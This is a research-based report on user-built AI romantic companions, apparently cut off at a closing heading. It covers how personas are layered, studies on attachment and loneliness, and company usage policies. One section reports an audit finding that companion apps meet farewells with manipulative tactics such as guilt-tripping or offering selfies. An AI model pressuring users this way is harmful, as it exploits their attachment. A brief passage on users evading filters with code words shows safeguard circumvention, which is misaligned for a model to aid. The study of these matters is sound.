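# Regulating AI romantic companions that users build themselves

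## What does it mean to build a companion yourself, and who controls which part?

An AI romantic companion is a chatbot that plays a lover or spouse, mostly in text and sometimes by voice, over weeks or years of conversation. Its *persona* is the name, character, history and manner that a language model is instructed to maintain. Companies wrote the first widely used romantic personas. Many people now write their own, often in a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT that was not sold to them as a companion. A *user-built persona* is one whose instructions come mainly from a user.

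Responsibility for such a persona is hard to assign because several parties are involved. The *developer* trains the underlying model, the *operator* makes the chatbot service available, the *character author* writes the persona, and the user talks to it. One firm or person can hold two or three of these roles, and who holds which depends on how the author built the persona.

Replika and Character.AI established two models for who designs a companion. Replika, which Luka released in November 2017, gives each user a single companion designed by the company. The companion is free as a "friend", but users pay to make it a "partner" or "spouse". Replika had more than 40 million users by 2025. Character.AI, which two former Google engineers founded in 2021 and opened to the public in September 2022, let anyone describe a character and publish it for strangers to chat with. The company barred under-18s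 from chatting with its characters in November 2025. In October 2026 it filed for bankruptcy and agreed to sell assets to Disney.

### How a language model keeps up a character

A language model takes in a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible next word is (strictly, each fragment of a word). The service running the model picks one of the likely words, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the reply is complete. Between replies the model itself retains nothing. If a character is to stay the same from one message to the next, the service has to hand the model the same material every time, so each word comes out of a calculation of this form:

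*P*(next word | operator's instructions, character description, stored memory, conversation so far; θ)

Everything before the semicolon is plain text, and whoever has access to it can rewrite it in a minute. θ stands for the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Changing the weights requires training the model further, which usually takes more money and skill than a private person has.

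Suppose a woman wants a partner called Daniel and writes this:

> You are Daniel, 41, a boatbuilder from Galway and my partner of two years. You are dry, patient and a little vain about your cooking. You call me "love" and you never lecture. You remember what I tell you and ask about it later.

One evening she types that her sister has rung again and that she has had enough of all of it. Only some of the companion's reply comes from the description she wrote. It calls her "love", makes a dry remark about her sister's timing, guesses that they quarrelled over their mother's house, and asks directly what she means by "all of it".

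The model supplied the English, the general knowledge of how sisters quarrel, and a default temperament. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted this kind of temperament in the open model Llama-3.1-70B. They found a pattern of internal activity that goes with seeking a relationship and added it in amounts from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (warm and chummy). They preferred this to written instructions partly because users could less easily talk the model out of the setting. They also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behavior rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. So a Daniel whose author asked only for "dry" and "patient" may still seek closeness because of how the developer made the model.

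The plain question about "all of it" probably came from the operator. Operators place their own instructions before all other text, and users normally never see them. These instructions might limit the length of replies, forbid the model to pass for a human, or require it to follow up on any remark that could suggest suicide. Developers generally train models to rank these instructions above the user's, so they override "you never lecture" when the two conflict. Some operators also run separate software that screens each message and can send a worrying one to a different model, which then replies in place of the one that usually plays Daniel.

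Her description explains the "love" and the dryness, but the mother's house came from memory, meaning notes, summaries or old chats that the service saved earlier and added back into the text. The line "You remember what I tell you" stores nothing, and without a record the model will tend to make things up. Memory of this kind, or stored instructions, turns a persona into a *persistent persona*, one that carries over from one session to the next. The text has limited room, so a person or software also decides what to leave out.

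The last layer, which is optional, is fine-tuning, or further training on chosen conversations. It changes θ itself, so the model keeps a certain manner even without a description in its prompt. Users can affect this layer without noticing. Character.AI let them rate each reply from one to four stars, and the ratings changed that character and, to a smaller degree, the whole system.

### Daniel built four ways

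In the first arrangement, a *companion app* with a ready-made persona, the woman picks a male partner, names him Daniel and chooses some traits. She can include the boatyard only if the app has a field for it. The company writes most of the persona, so the partner barely counts as user-built. The company also stores the chats and can read them. It can close her account or change the partner overnight, as Luka did in February 2023 when it removed erotic talk from Replika within days of an order from Italy's data protection authority.

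An app like this can use a model it doesn't own, either by paying another firm to process each message or by running a model whose weights are public. In early 2023, the default character on the app Chai, Eliza, ran on a model that Chai had adapted from GPT-J, which the research group EleutherAI had trained and released. In such cases, the model's developer and the app's operator are different organizations with different powers. A developer that rents out its model handles every message and can change or withdraw the model, though it may know nothing about the woman beyond what the app passes on. A developer that has published its weights doesn't handle the messages and can't change or withdraw the copies that others are running.

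On a *platform of user-written characters*, she can paste in the whole description and add a greeting and some sample dialogue. If she keeps Daniel private, she is both author and user. If she publishes him, a stranger can become attached to Daniel without reading the description, and she normally won't see their conversations. The platform can see both the description and the conversations, and it can remove the character for everyone. Character.AI did this with a character modelled on a murder victim after the victim's father alerted the company.

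The third way is to turn a *general assistant* into a companion. She puts the description into the custom instructions, a settings box whose text the service adds to every chat, and lets the memory feature collect the rest. The developer and operator are usually the same company, such as OpenAI for ChatGPT. The company can read everything on its servers, but it has no single record of Daniel to inspect or delete, because the persona is spread across the settings box, saved notes, old chats and perhaps a file on her laptop. The company can suspend her account or tighten its filters. Its greatest power over Daniel is that it can replace the model, which it does for all users at once and for reasons unrelated to him.

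Last, she can download an open model and run it on *her own computer* with a program such as Ollama. She then writes the top-level instructions as well as the description, so she is in effect her own operator. Unless she connects an outside service, no company sees her conversations. The developer cannot change her copy or switch it off. Its only remaining influence is through the license and the habits it trained into the model before release, and a user with enough skill can train those habits away. The warmth dial that Kirk and colleagues built requires this kind of access.

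| Layer | Companion app | Character platform | General assistant | Own computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | Operator, or a developer it rents from | Operator, or a developer it rents from | Operator, usually also the developer | Developer until release, then the user |
| Hidden instructions | Operator | Operator | Operator | User |
| Character description | Mostly operator; user picks name and traits | Character author | User, sometimes with text the model drafted | User |
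| Memory | Operator | Operator, with some editing by the user | Operator's store plus the user's own files | User |
| Further training | Operator or developer | Operator or developer; user ratings may feed in | Developer | User, given skill and hardware |

### What people do on general assistants

*Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026), by a University of Toronto team, gives the fullest account of the third arrangement. The team gathered posts, survey responses and interviews between October and December 2025. They collected 41,867 posts and comments, mainly from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum with over 75,000 members. They surveyed people who had been in a close relationship, romantic or platonic, with a general-purpose chatbot for at least two months, and kept 43 of 502 responses after removing spam and poor-quality answers. They also interviewed 13 people for 60 to 80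 minutes each. Eleven were women, seven were between 35 and 44, and the interviewees' relationships had lasted from 4 to 28 months.

The interviewees ranged from those who designed their companion to those who let its character emerge. Four had shaped a personality with custom prompts, much as Daniel's creator does. Others preferred to "discover" their companion. They asked the model to choose its own name, let a manner settle over many chats, and only then wrote custom instructions to preserve it. One had the model write the instructions. In terms of layers, the discovered character came from the model's default temperament and the user's own earlier messages, which feed into every new reply. Some interviewees recognized this, and one thought that a companion's flirting mirrored their own.

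Users build their companions to different degrees. Someone who wrote a four-sentence description of a boatbuilder can point to what they wrote. Someone who chatted for three months and then asked the model to describe itself has a persona with no clear author, although the settings box looks the same in both cases.

Keeping a companion consistent takes work. Interviewees kept "memory documents", records of milestones and the companion's traits, in the chatbot's own memory and in outside programs such as Google Docs, and pruned them as the space filled up. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of the same forum, contains similar techniques. One user advised having the model describe its own style once, then pasting this "voice DNA" back into the instructions whenever the style drifted. Another planned to vary her companion from day to day with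 a document of parameters, such as mood, hunger and how well the companion had slept, each given a random number at the start of a chat.

The third task is recovery. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and, with little warning, replaced GPT-4o, the model many companions had run on. Most of Lee and colleagues' interviewees responded to such changes with "anchor words", set phrases that pull the model back toward its old manner. One wrote "glow" for "love" to avoid setting off a filter. Two added disclaimers saying they knew the relationship was a simulation. Several copied their instructions and logs to a rival service such as Claude, Grok or Gemini, and one moved to a model on a home computer. In that last case, the persona may read much as before, but the company that ran the old model can no longer see or stop it.

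Survey respondents rated themselves as the strongest influence on the relationship, followed by the companion and then the company. The difference between their ratings of themselves and the company was statistically significant, but the difference between the companion and the company was not. Respondents may well overrate their own influence, since the company's contribution is mostly invisible until it changes. The sample was also small and sympathetic to companions. Lee and colleagues recruited through companion communities, whose moderators reviewed the questions beforehand, and they do not present the survey as representative. People who quit in disgust or distress are unlikely to stay in those communities. The study is therefore good evidence of what committed users do, but it can't reliably show how common those practices are.

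### Drifting in

None of the 13 interviewees had set out to find a partner. Some first used AI for job applications or work advice, and others for fiction and role-play. In the survey, where respondents could choose several aims, 65.1% named curiosity or entertainment, 41.9% productivity, and 23.3% starting a relationship.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues found a smaller difference in the same direction. They ran 1,506 of the forum's top-ranked posts through an AI classifier, which labelled 10.2% as describing a relationship that grew unintentionally and 6.5% as describing a deliberate search. Unintentional relationships therefore appear more common, but the size of the difference is uncertain. More than four fifths of the posts fell under neither label, and when the team repeated the whole classification with a second model, the two models agreed only moderately.

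It may also be specific to general assistants, since somebody who installs Replika has chosen a companion before the first message. Lee and colleagues admitted only people with a companion on a general-purpose chatbot, so the fact that 93% of their respondents used ChatGPT is weak evidence of its share of AI romance. The posts that Pataranutaporn and colleagues read mention OpenAI's systems far more often (36.7%) than Character.AI (2.6%) or Replika (1.6%), but Replika's users have their own forum and may be undercounted. Researchers no longer study only the dedicated apps. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), an interview and diary study of 16 people who had AI partners while aged 18 to 25, deliberately included users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok.

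### How common it is

Published figures range from 4% to a third of adults, mostly because surveys ask different questions. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026* and found that 44% used ChatGPT. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) breaks the results down by purpose and reports that 10% of adults used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship, the low end of the range.

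In Britain, Kirk and colleagues asked 2,028 adults a broader question, whether they had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. 33% said yes, and 4% did so daily. Of those who said yes, 68% used general-purpose systems and 5% used products designed for companionship. Yet *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) reports that 20.2% of its sample had tried an AI companion on a platform such as Replika or Character.AI. Of these, nearly a third had done so once or twice, and 7.6% were daily users, or about 1.5% of the whole sample.

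The most useful survey question about romance comes from a US poll of May 2026. Rainie and Husser (2026), *The Rise of AI Companions*, class 27% of adult internet users as companion users. This category is broad, because Elon University's summary report on the poll, *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), counts anyone who used a chatbot for amusement. Of these companion users, 9% had used AI for romantic chat in the past six months, or about 2.4% of adult internet users, which is several million people. In the same group, 28% had told a chatbot how to treat them, 19% had given it a name and 16% had set personality traits, while 55% had customized nothing. ChatGPT was the main chatbot for 54% and Character.AI for 1%. Replika was not among the listed answers.

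The numbers are higher among young adults. Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues (2026) report in *Secret Soulmates* that 15% of young American adults who are dating, engaged or married regularly use a chatbot that simulates a committed partner. They also cite a Gallup survey that found 10% of 18- to 28-year-olds doing something similar at least monthly, and their own earlier finding that one in five US adults had used an AI romantic companion. That last figure is hard to reconcile with Pew's 4% for companionship of any kind, even if some people would not call an erotic chat "companionship". The two institutes behind the report exist partly to promote marriage, and it calls these relationships "counterfeit". This does not make the count wrong, but the Pew and Elon figures seem safer to rely on for adults of all ages.

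None of these surveys measures how many people have written a romantic persona themselves. Rainie and Husser asked about romantic chat and customizing but reported the answers separately. If their respondents answered candidly, the share who did both cannot exceed that 2.4%.

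## Do romantic AI companions make people dependent?

Experiments show that a warmer chatbot makes people more attached to it, and that this attachment can grow even as they enjoy the conversations less. It is much less certain that romantic companions often lead to loss of control or make people lonelier. The strongest trials did not recruit people with AI partners, and research on people who do have them relies mainly on forum posts, surveys and interviews.

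*Dependence* is use that a person finds hard to control or that displaces other parts of life. Researchers often measure something related instead, such as attachment or heavy use. A woman who builds a companion called Daniel is attached to him if she feels sad when she closes the chat, and her use is heavy if she talks to him for three hours a night. She has lost control if she keeps resolving to stop at midnight and failing, and Daniel has displaced human contact if she no longer calls her sister because he is easier to talk to. She could be attached without any of the rest. Some users grieve when a company changes the model behind their companion, which is evidence of attachment but not of lost control.

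Attachment, dependence, heavy use and displacement each need their own measure, and a high score on any of them is not a diagnosis. For attachment, Kirk and colleagues asked participants every week how sad they felt when conversations ended. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) lists the questionnaires that OpenAI and MIT used in a joint trial: the ADS-9 for emotional dependence and the PCUS for problematic use, both scored from 1 to 5, and the ULS-8 for loneliness, scored from 1 to 4. Heavy use is the easiest to measure because a service can count minutes and messages, although on a general assistant the count also includes non-romantic uses such as recipes and work. To measure displacement, researchers have to ask about life offline, such as how much time someone spends with other people in person.

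### Why surveys leave the question open

People with AI companions may be lonelier than others because lonely people look for companions, because companions make people lonelier, or because something else, such as a divorce, causes both. A survey taken once can't separate these explanations, since it measures only their sum:

gap between users and non-users = effect of the companion on its users + gap that would exist without it

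In a hypothetical survey, companion users average 2.6 on a four-point loneliness scale and non-users average 2.2. This 0.4-point gap could appear whether companions reduce users' loneliness or increase it. If users would have scored 2.8 without their companions, the companions are helping them, even though they are still lonelier than non-users. If they would have scored 2.2, the companions account for the whole gap.

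Some findings don't show whether companions make people lonelier or lonelier people seek them out. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) raises this problem about an earlier survey of students who used Replika. Those students were lonelier than the average student and also felt strongly supported by the app, which fits either explanation. A similar problem affects the research in *Nature Human Behaviour* covered by Stanford HAI's news report *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026). The researchers found lower well-being among people with small social networks who sought emotional support from companions. Companions may harm these people most, as the headline suggests, or these people may simply have had the most troubles to begin with.

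Surveying the same people several times at least shows which change came first. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. The results differed between two measures of loneliness. With a single question about emotional isolation, a rise in social chatbot use predicted a later rise in loneliness. With a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn calls the effect of use on loneliness the more surprising and important half of the result, but it is also the less secure half because it appears on only one of the two measures. Folk and Dunn describe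 the analysis as exploratory and urge caution. An event between two surveys, such as a bereavement, could still raise both chatbot use and loneliness.

For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to still do so at the follow-up. They also tended to use them more for companionship by then, even after the team controlled for how much companionship they had sought at first. This is consistent with reports from users of general assistants who describe drifting into a relationship.

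Chatbot use at the start did not directly predict lower well-being a year later, but use at the follow-up was associated with lower well-being and less time spent with people in person. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as chatbot time replacing time with people, which then lowers well-being. But the link they estimate through in-person contact is tiny, at about 0.02 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread of scores between people). They also asked about in-person contact only in the second survey, along with the later chatbot use and well-being, so the data would look the same if people lost touch with friends first and then turned to Character.AI. The heaviest users at the start were the least likely to return, so the study may have lost some of the people most relevant to this question. Fewer than 4% of those who returned and still used chatbots described theirs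 as a romantic or intimate partner.

### Relief over minutes and days

The best evidence of benefit comes from short experiments. De Freitas and colleagues measured people's loneliness before and after they talked to an AI companion, talked to another person, watched YouTube videos or did nothing. The companion reduced loneliness about as much as another person did, and more than the videos. People underestimated how much it would help. Another experiment compared the companion with an assistant that showed no empathy and with a much simpler bot. Feeling heard explained more of the reduction in loneliness than the chatbot's competence did.

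De Freitas and colleagues also ran a week-long study in which people talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day. Their loneliness fell, but so did the comparison group's, so the drop from the first day to the last overstates the companion's effect.

The human conversation partners in the first comparison were strangers, so they had little relationship with the participants. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an experiment with somewhat closer human relationships. People who texted every day with a randomly assigned human peer became less lonely than people who texted with an AI companion. However, the human pairs had met briefly face to face beforehand, and it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered anything from one day to the next. The same paper cites a six-week study in which college students with a wellness companion ended up with better emotional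 and general well-being than students without one. That app was designed to improve well-being, so the result may not apply to a character meant to be a boyfriend.

A companion can bring relief and still create dependence. If Daniel reliably makes a bad evening better, the woman who wrote him benefits, but she also has a reason to open the chat on the next bad evening instead of calling someone.

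### Four weeks of conversation

The OpenAI and MIT trial doesn't show that chatbots cause loneliness, though people cite it more than any other study as proof that they do. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) assigned 981 people to use a chatbot for four weeks by text, neutral voice or engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations with it. They found no significant effect of any condition on loneliness, time with real people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

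In the trial, people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. Greater trust in the chatbot and greater social attraction to it also went with more emotional dependence and problematic use. But the team did not randomize how much people used it, so this part of the trial, like a survey, can't establish cause. Lonely people may have talked to the chatbot more, or talking to it more may have made people lonely. And because everyone in the trial used a chatbot, it can't show whether four weeks with one is better or worse than four weeks without.

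Kirk and colleagues used the dial described earlier to randomize the chatbot's warmth across five settings, from cold to warm. Their 2,028 British participants had a five-to-ten-minute conversation with it every weekday for four weeks. The team also assigned people to discuss either personal matters or British politics, and gave some of the models access to earlier chats. Participants gave most ratings on a scale from 0 to 100.

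At first, people found the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. People with warm models nevertheless became more attached. Over the month, they were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended than people with cold models, and their sadness grew faster from week to week. Most of the growth came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. People in all groups also felt less understood over time, and the decline was steeper with warm models. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation between "wanting" and "liking", which is one way that dependence on a drug or an activity can develop.

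The researchers also checked whether people acted on their attachment. At the end of the study, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month of conversations as in a separate study where people had only one conversation. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies, so the comparison is only suggestive.

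Kirk and colleagues' most direct evidence on dependence is that 23.0% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. They estimate that warm models produce one additional person with this pattern for every 23 users, compared with cold models. For warm models that also discuss personal matters, as a romantic companion would, the estimate is one in 11, compared with cold models that discuss politics. Because one in 23 is only about four percentage points, the pattern must also have been common among people with cold models. Some of it may come from people who were bored with the conversations but expected to miss a daily routine.

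Warm models lifted people's mood by about 2.5 points right after a conversation, though the effect shrank over the month. After four weeks, they had made no detectable difference to emotional or social health. People who discussed personal matters finished with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues suspect this reflects a missed benefit more than a direct harm, because they did no worse than people who had talked to the AI only once.

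This is the best available evidence that a developer's choice can cause attachment in users. The effect was largest at a moderate setting of +0.5, and the typical model released in 2025 was already at about +0.3. But the participants had not chosen their chatbot or given it a name and a history, and they talked to it for minutes a day. An average over the general population can also hide rare but severe harm, such as the deaths that families blame on chatbots in lawsuits.

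### Taking the chatbot away

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, studied the effects of chatbots by having people stop using them. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned each to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension enforced this by blocking 36 services.

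The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations. They also reported more in-person contact and felt better supported. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Some participants said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from AI. The two-week group's mood and broader well-being did not change significantly.

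The effect is small, and the trial had some weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in. The two-week group could earn an $80 bonus for abstaining, while the one-day group could earn less than $6. In the two-week group, 86% completed the final survey, compared with 74% in the one-day group. Zhao and colleagues corrected for the missing answers statistically and got similar results, but no correction can fully make up for missing answers when people leave for unknown reasons.

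The bigger difficulty in applying the trial to romantic companions is that more than four fifths of participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. Only 3.2% of the topics in the conversations the team collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. The trial therefore supports the idea that a chatbot can displace human contact even when people aren't looking for company, but it can't show what would happen to someone who gave up an AI partner. She might see more of her friends, as these participants did, or she might lose the only conversation of the day that made her feel heard. Participants who had held their accounts longer benefited more, but the benefit did not depend on how many minutes a day they spent on AI. Hours of use may therefore be a poor guide to who is losing human contact.

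### Clinging goodbyes and other hooks

Some companion apps make it harder for people to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested PolyBuzz, Character.AI, Talkie, Chai, Replika and the wellness app Flourish. In each test, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said goodbye. They report that companions answered 37% of farewells with one of six manipulative tactics, such as trying to make the user feel guilty for leaving early or offering a selfie to look at before going.

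A model wrote the user's side of what the paper's abstract calls "real farewells", so the 37% describes how the apps respond when a user says goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues found a farewell in only 12% to 23% of real conversations from three chatbots, although the share passed half in some of the longest ones. The users in those long conversations are probably the most engaged, and so the most exposed to such replies.

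The team then tested the tactics on 3,300 US adults in controlled chats. The most effective ones increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The tactics also made them more likely to say they would abandon the app, so prolonging a chat may lead users to quit sooner. These results don't measure dependence over months, but they do show that a companion can get people to stay longer than they meant to, which is a small loss of control.

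It is harder to say who is responsible when a companion pleads with a user to stay. On a platform where users write the characters, the plea could come from the operator's instructions, the model's training or a user who wrote the character as a jealous boyfriend. The audit recorded the replies but did not trace their cause. It also left out general assistants, so the 37% is not an estimate of how often a companion like Daniel would behave this way on ChatGPT.

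Other hooks are built into the app rather than the conversation. For *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) tested Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi with a fixed script, before and after paying. In all five, they found many dark patterns, meaning interface designs that benefit the company at the user's expense. When a user closes a chat on HiWaifu, a pop-up suggests similar characters. Linky has daily tasks and slot-machine games. Someone who builds a companion on her own computer avoids all of these designs. Rauh and colleagues documented the designs but did not measure their effects on users.

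### What people with AI partners report

The largest study of addiction-like signs in this area, *Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), is based on 248,830 posts from seven Reddit forums. The researchers used the language model Llama 3.3 to find 8,207 described interactions between a person and an AI companion, and to assign each companion a role. The most common roles were "friend" (36%) and "romantic partner" (31%). "Soulmate" was a separate category, with under 2%.

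Agarwal and colleagues adapted their signs of addiction from a well-known list by the psychologist Mark Griffiths. The list has six components: the activity dominates a person's life, changes their mood, has to increase to keep satisfying them, causes withdrawal when it stops, conflicts with other commitments, and draws them back after they quit. The adapted version replaced the third component with "attachment to chatbot", which is different from needing more and more of the activity.

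The model detected mood change in 38% of interactions with romantic companions, long-term effects on the person's temperament and routines in 29%, and strong attachment in 15%. Disruption to daily life was more typical of companions that acted as a coach (25%), a guardian (19%) or a friend (17%). If this is right, other roles deserve attention too, and a companion that gives advice may interfere more with work and relationships than a romantic one.

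The threshold for an addiction sign was very low, however. One of the paper's examples is a woman who sent her AI boyfriend a picture of a burrito and was then "completely distracted at work". Agarwal and colleagues count this as two signs of addiction, mood change and dominance over daily life, and as both a benefit and a harm. By this standard, most people in the first month of a human romance would show signs of addiction. The mood category is especially weak, because a helpful companion also lifts someone's mood. The model's labels for addiction signs were 80% accurate when compared with human judgments on a small sample, but this doesn't show that the labels are a good measure of addiction.

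The percentages also describe interactions in posts, not people. One user can post many times, and someone who uses a companion for years may never post. The team extracted 11,245 statements of benefit and 10,852 of harm, but those totals don't show whether companions do more good or harm, since people write when something unusual has happened. For r/CharacterAI, the team kept only posts with substantial approval from other members, which may favor dramatic ones.

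Pataranutaporn and colleagues grouped posts on the Reddit forum r/MyBoyfriendIsAI by content and found that one of the six main themes was support and bonding among members. Some people have thus found human company through their AI partners, at least online, which addiction scales don't measure. The posts don't show whether these members see their friends and families less. *Technically Love* (2026) points out that Reddit studies of AI romance have usually covered only a few communities, and the mood of a single supportive forum may not be typical.

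### Does writing the persona change the risk?

None of the studies above compared people who wrote their own persona with people who took a ready-made one. Agarwal and colleagues studied posts about both kinds but sorted them by the companion's role, not by who wrote the persona. About 62% of their posts came from the Replika forum and under 2% from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, so their findings mostly concern personas that users did not write. Writing a persona could plausibly affect dependence in several ways, some of which the trials tested indirectly.

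The work users put into building a companion is one reason to expect more dependence. If the user who built Daniel gave him up, she would also lose the work she has put into writing and maintaining him. Maintaining him also takes time and gives her a reason to return on days when she has nothing to say to him.

A partner that a user writes herself can also suit her unusually well. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, attachment was greatest at moderate warmth and fell when the model became too effusive. A company has to choose a level of warmth that suits most of its customers, but a user writing her own partner can keep adjusting it until she finds the level she responds to best. She can also remove traits that would make a human partner tiring, for example with the line "you never lecture".

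One result from the trial suggests that a close fit matters less than this implies. Giving the model access to earlier chats had mostly no effect, although participants clearly noticed it, rating the model's memory at 83.6 out of 100 with access and 33.0 without. Warm models seemed more personalized even to people whose earlier chats they could not access. General warmth may therefore cause much of the effect that users attribute to being known. But a model that remembers a user's conversations differs from a character the user designed, so this is weak evidence about Daniel.

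In an earlier draft, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues made a related guess that text leaves users more room to project a persona of their own onto the chatbot. Their revised analysis found no significant difference between text and voice, so the trial doesn't support the idea that this extra room makes text riskier.

Knowing that a companion is artificial might instead reduce dependence. Daniel's author typed the word that made him patient and can reread it in the settings, which could stop her from mistaking his devotion for a feeling. But Kirk and colleagues' participants mostly saw their AI as a tool and did not believe that AI is conscious, and warm models still made them sadder at parting. A month with a warm model also raised their belief in AI consciousness by about 5 points. Knowing that a companion is artificial evidently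 doesn't prevent attachment, though it might still help someone control her use. This protection may also be weaker for people who "discovered" their companion through conversation instead of writing the character themselves.

People who build their own companions can write limits into the character. For example, a woman who has built a companion called Daniel could instruct him to say goodnight at 11:30 p.m. and to ask whether she has called her sister. A ready-made app may not let users add such instructions. But she can also delete the instructions whenever she wants to keep talking.

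A trial could separate the effect of writing a partner from the effect of having one that suits the user. People in the first group would write their own partners, those in the second would each receive a partner written by someone in the first group, and those in the third would each receive one that another person had written to match their stated preferences. If the first group became more dependent than the third, writing the partner would be the likely cause. If the third group became more dependent than the second, the likely cause would be the partner's fit with their preferences.

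## What do the companies' own terms allow, and whom do they hold responsible?

Chatbot companies generally let adults have a romantic companion and hold those users responsible for its replies. The written terms don't fully determine what users get, because a model may refuse something its operator permits or produce something its operator prohibits. Some terms are also much older than others. OpenAI's current usage policy took effect in November 2026, whereas Replika was still using terms from February 2023 when researchers checked in late 2025.

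### What OpenAI forbids on ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, contain no general ban on romantic or sexual roleplay for adults. OpenAI forbids sexual violence, non-consensual intimate content, sexual roleplay involving minors and anything else that sexualizes people under 18. None of the changes listed in OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) concerns adult companions.

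OpenAI used to be stricter about users publishing romantic companions. Its January 2024 policy barred custom GPTs "dedicated to fostering romantic companionship" (a custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that someone sets up with their own instructions and can share). The current policy has no such ban, so it doesn't prevent the woman who wrote Daniel from sharing him with strangers.

Some of OpenAI's general bans could still apply to Daniel, depending on how she builds him. She cannot use a real man's voice or photorealistic image without his consent in a way that people could mistake for the real thing. If she published Daniel as a therapist instead of a boatbuilder, she could not imply that he was licensed. OpenAI also bans circumventing safeguards. Writing "glow" for "love" to get past a filter, as one of Lee and colleagues' interviewees did, arguably breaks this rule even though OpenAI doesn't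 forbid affection.

The least obvious problem is OpenAI's rule against using its models or their output to train a substitute for them. If she fine-tuned an open model on two years of saved chats so that she could run Daniel on her laptop, she might well be in breach, since OpenAI applies the rule to people who do the work themselves and lists no exemption for private use. Pasting the same chats into another model's prompt involves no training, so the rule doesn't seem to cover it.

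OpenAI says it holds people accountable for inappropriate use, and the first penalty it lists is loss of access. It also reserves the right to withhold access whenever it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else, although users can appeal. Its terms of use from December 2024 gave users whatever rights the company had in the model's replies. The same terms capped what OpenAI could owe a user at $100 or the amount the user had paid over the previous year, whichever was greater, so on paper a user could claim little if those replies hurt her.

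The usage policies also bind companies that pay to use OpenAI's models, including those that make companion apps. Until November 2022, these companies had to register their applications with OpenAI. OpenAI now relies on monitoring. It requires prior approval for services that resell direct access to its models, but not for apps that build a model into their own features. A new companion app can therefore launch before anyone at OpenAI has looked at it.

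### Whose instructions the model follows

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is the company's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI sorts instructions into five levels of authority, and a higher level overrides a lower one:

1. Root: OpenAI's fixed rules, which nobody can override in a conversation.
2. System: OpenAI's rules that can vary with the product or with the user, for example by age.
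3. Developer: instructions from whoever builds an application on the model.
4. User: instructions from the person chatting.
5. Guideline: defaults that context alone can override.

OpenAI puts as many of its defaults as it can at the lowest level, where a user's request can override them implicitly. In its own example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly permits swearing. Similarly, a user who asks the model to play a dry, slightly vain boatbuilder doesn't have to tell it to drop its default politeness.

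Daniel's description normally has the authority of a user's instruction. If its author publishes him as a custom GPT, she takes on the developer's role, and her description outranks anything a stranger types to him. If it tells Daniel to call users "love", that instruction could in principle override a stranger's request that he stop. Publishing a character gives its author some power over other people's conversations, which is a reason to treat her differently from someone who writes only for herself.

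OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes reorganizing the document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and minimizing harm. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the old and new versions and finds the ranking of instructions fundamentally unchanged. It also quotes a passage relevant to dependence, in which OpenAI wants the model to consider what a user might regret on reflection, and to raise it when appropriate, but not to treat its own prediction as the user's decision. By that standard, the model could mention that it is two in the morning and that she has work tomorrow, but it should not stop playing Daniel because it has concluded that she would be better off without him.

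These are aims, and OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that the models it had released did not yet fully meet them.

### Erotica: permitted on paper, refused in the chat

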